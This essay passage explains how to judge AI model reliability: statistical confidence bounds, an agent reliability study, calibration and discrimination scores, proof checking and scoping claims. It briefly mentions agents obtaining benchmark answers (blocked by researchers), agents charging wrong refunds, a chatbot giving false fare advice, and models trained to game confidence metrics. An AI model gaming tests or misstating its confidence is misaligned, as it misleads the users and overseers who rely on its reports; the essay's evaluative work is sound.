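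Queloz and Beckmann regard the results as hints rather than proof, partly because we can't tell from a failure what caused it. The cause matters less to the doctor than to a developer, because the doctor only has to decide whether to act on the diagnosis. She could still try giving the model more time to reason.

A bigger problem for her is the number of tests. Suppose a model answers n questions correctly in a row, and the questions are a fair sample of the cases she cares about. She can be 95% confident that its error rate is below e if

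(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

She needs 59 correct answers in a row to be confident that the error rate is below the 5% in the cost example, and 299 to be confident that it is below 1%. Many people start to rely on a model after three correct answers, which rule out only error rates above 63%. The test cases also have to resemble the ones she will use the model for, because she would learn little about an unfamiliar case from 59 familiar ones.

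### Measuring reliability

An organisation can test a model on a much larger scale. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models as *agents*, which take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Their criteria come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

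- *Consistency* is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is how well it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that fail.
- *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence shows whether it has succeeded.
- *Safety*, in a narrow sense, is how seldom it breaks its rules and how little harm results when it does.

Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires steps such as browsing the web and reading files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Where the developers allowed it, the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable token. Results can still vary at this setting because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

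To measure whether outcomes are consistent, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. The variance of the runs is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score for the task:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task can score as follows:

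| Successful runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets the same score as one that always succeeds, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to keep reliability separate from ability. If an agent always fails a task, its users can learn not to give it that task. But the score can fall when an agent improves. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in three runs out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.04.

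Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists an agent that succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while GPT-5.5 succeeds 71.1% of the time and scores 0.71. The consistency score alone is therefore not enough for choosing an agent. For someone who needs a task done correctly every time, a more useful measure is the probability that every run succeeds. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that five runs all succeed is p⁵, which is 0 for an agent that always fails and about 33% for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

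(An early version of the formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it, so older figures for consistent outcomes are too low.)

### What the measurements show

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate in customer service and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. An agent can be much more reliable at one kind of work than another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

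The main conclusion depends partly on the design of the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy in difficult conditions with its own accuracy in normal ones, so even a very weak agent can score close to 1 on it. The agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time scores 0.69 overall and the best agent scores 0.87, so even a large improvement would look small.

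The separate scores are more informative. Between those two agents, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84, but consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.82. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents still performed well when tools broke or data formats changed. Some had more trouble with reworded instructions, and one lost 24% of its accuracy when the instructions imitated real users' casual style, with abbreviations and typos.

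Recent models also broke fewer rules, though they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. For example, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and deletes a database the other 1% would still have a very high average score.

Good tests are hard to build. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. An agent that solved a task correctly but didn't match a faulty answer key would have looked both wrong and overconfident. The researchers also found and blocked three ways for agents to get GAIA's answers, including from copies of the test online. A firm that builds tests from its own recent cases is less exposed to leaks, and it learns how well the model does the work the firm wants done.

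*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the scores separate and setting a minimum for each one before testing starts. This is sensible, because a high score for robustness can't make up for wrong refunds. A firm that sets the minimums after seeing the results can also choose ones that its favourite agent already passes.

Test results also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that fits both. That evidence may no longer apply if the model, its tools or its documents change. In one example, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed, so testing the language model alone might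 never reveal the problem.

### Calibration

If an agent's confidence ratings reliably showed which of its answers were doubtful, users could check only those. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. They grouped tasks with similar ratings, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracted the average gap from 1 to get a calibration score. Scores on the Princeton tracker range from 0.36 to 0.93, which correspond to average gaps of 64 and 7 percentage points. Newer models did better, especially Claude models.

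Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence ratings are useful. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model C's confidence rating is 80% for every answer. Model D's is 97.5% for 80 answers, of which 78 are correct, and 10% for the other 20, of which two are correct. Both models are perfectly calibrated. At the prices in the cost example, Model C's user should check all 100 answers, which costs 500. Model D's user can check the 20 doubtful answers for 100 and accept two errors for 200, a total of 300.

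Model D has better *discrimination*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model D scores 0.94, while Model C scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The real agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate of them, which succeeded 80.0% of the time, scored only 0.54. In customer service, discrimination has generally improved in newer models. On GAIA it hasn't, and some recent models are worse than older ones.

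The tracker's figures also allow a simple test of whether the agents' ratings were worth having. For predictability, Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the *Brier score*:

1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's confidence in a task, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent with accuracy a that always stated a as its confidence would score 1 − a(1 − a). The agent with 80.0% accuracy would have scored 0.84 this way, but it actually scored 0.81. In total, 12 of the 15 agents would have scored higher with a constant rating. GPT-5.5 is one of the exceptions, with a score of 0.82 compared with 0.79 for a constant rating.

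A firm that has tested an agent can know its average accuracy, which the agent itself can't know in advance. For most of these agents, the firm should trust its own measurements over the agent's stated confidence, such as 95%. The ratings may still help the firm decide which answers to check first, since every agent's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least slightly better than chance. Other ways of estimating confidence may work better, but many require access to the model's internal calculations, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

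### Checking the answer instead

If an answer is easy to check, users may not need to know how the model reached it. Mathematics is the clearest example. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The three checkers that accepted Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem would have accepted the same proof from a person or a random text generator, so we can be confident in the proof whatever we think about Claude's understanding.

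Someone still has to check that the proof proves the right statement. If the formal version of Claude's theorem had mistakenly allowed the more general spaces that Enflo and Read dealt with in the 1980s, the checkers could have accepted a proof of a known result. Formal languages can also give familiar symbols unfamiliar meanings. In Lean, a language that many mathematicians use for this work, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because they can't be negative. A mathematician has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but this usually takes far less time than checking a long proof by hand.

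In most other fields, a check covers only part of an answer. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court. Anyone who looked these up would have found the errors, but accurate references wouldn't have shown that the report's conclusions were right. Rabanser and colleagues suggest partial checks for agents too. For example, a small program could stop an agent from deleting files outside one folder. If the program is simple enough to verify, nobody has to trust the agent to leave the other files alone, though the agent may still do its task badly.

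The cost of a check matters as much as its coverage. If an automatic check costs 0.5 instead of 5, the break-even error rate in the cost example falls from 5% to 0.5%. Checking is then worthwhile even for the familiar questions, which the model gets wrong 2% of the time.

Checking a model's answers against a second model is easy, but it helps less if the two tend to fail on the same questions. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, both models make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers reveals none of them.

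### Stating a claim with its scope

Chen and colleagues offer a five-step guide for working out what the evidence about a model supports. We can apply it to the claim that MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, understands medicine.

1. *Specify the system.* Microsoft tested MAI-DxO as a whole, so the results don't tell us how well a language model would do by itself.
2. *Specify the target.* The cases were simulated, and the system could ask questions and order tests. The target is diagnosis under those conditions, which leaves out treatment and most of the rest of medicine.
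3. *Choose a notion of understanding.* A hospital that only wants correct diagnoses can use an ability-based notion, with no requirement about history or experience.
4. *Compare the evidence with the claim.* On an ability-based notion, the system's score on very hard cases bears directly on the claim. On a model-based notion, it is only indirect evidence. If the evidence is narrower than the claim, the claim has to shrink.
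5. *State the conclusion.* MAI-DxO can diagnose hard simulated cases more accurately than general physicians with reference materials.

The conclusion is less exciting than the original claim, but a hospital can use it because it shows what kind of cases the evidence covers.

Specifying the system can be harder than it seems. Chen and colleagues note that a product that appears to be one model may send different questions to different models. A doctor who tests such a product on 59 difficult cases may therefore learn little about the model that later answers an easy case.

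### Who can apply the criteria, and where they conflict

A developer can use all of these criteria. A hospital or a large firm can usually run its own tests, but they take work. The consistency score requires 825 runs per agent on GAIA alone. An individual can try a few variations of a question and check the answer if there is a way to do so.

A Canadian legal case shows what can happen when the user has no practical way to test a system. A man asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot told him, wrongly and without any caveat, that he could apply for the reduction after his trip. The airline argued that he should have confirmed this elsewhere, but a tribunal held it responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Holding the company responsible also seems right as a general policy, because it can test a chatbot once for all its customers, who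 would otherwise each have to test it themselves.

The standard should also depend on whether a person reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. In terms of the cost example, the reviewer is a check the firm is already paying for. That check is less useful if the reviewer stops reading carefully after many correct answers.

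The criteria can conflict. Researchers might find sound circuitry in a model that often makes mistakes, while a model with no such evidence does well on every test. For cases like the tested ones, the test results should count for more, because they reflect everything that affects the answer, including any failure to use sound circuitry. For a new kind of case, the evidence about circuitry deserves more weight, since the test results may not apply.

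Criteria also conflict over whether to judge the answer or the reasoning. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the written reasoning behind it is invalid, and count it as a success when a system notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person to decide. A benchmark that marks only final answers would pass the first system and fail the second. I think Pan and colleagues are clearly right to credit asking for help, which is often what a user should want. Their rule about reasoning is harder to apply to LLMs, because the reasoning a model writes may not be how it reached its answer. The rule could therefore fail a model that used a sound method but described it badly.

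Developers can also weaken any criterion by training for it. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a model could learn to give lower confidence ratings without getting better at spotting its own mistakes. The agents' results on GAIA resemble this, since calibration improved but discrimination did not, although Rabanser and colleagues can't tell what the developers trained for. A firm can partly protect itself by keeping its test cases private and replacing them regularly.
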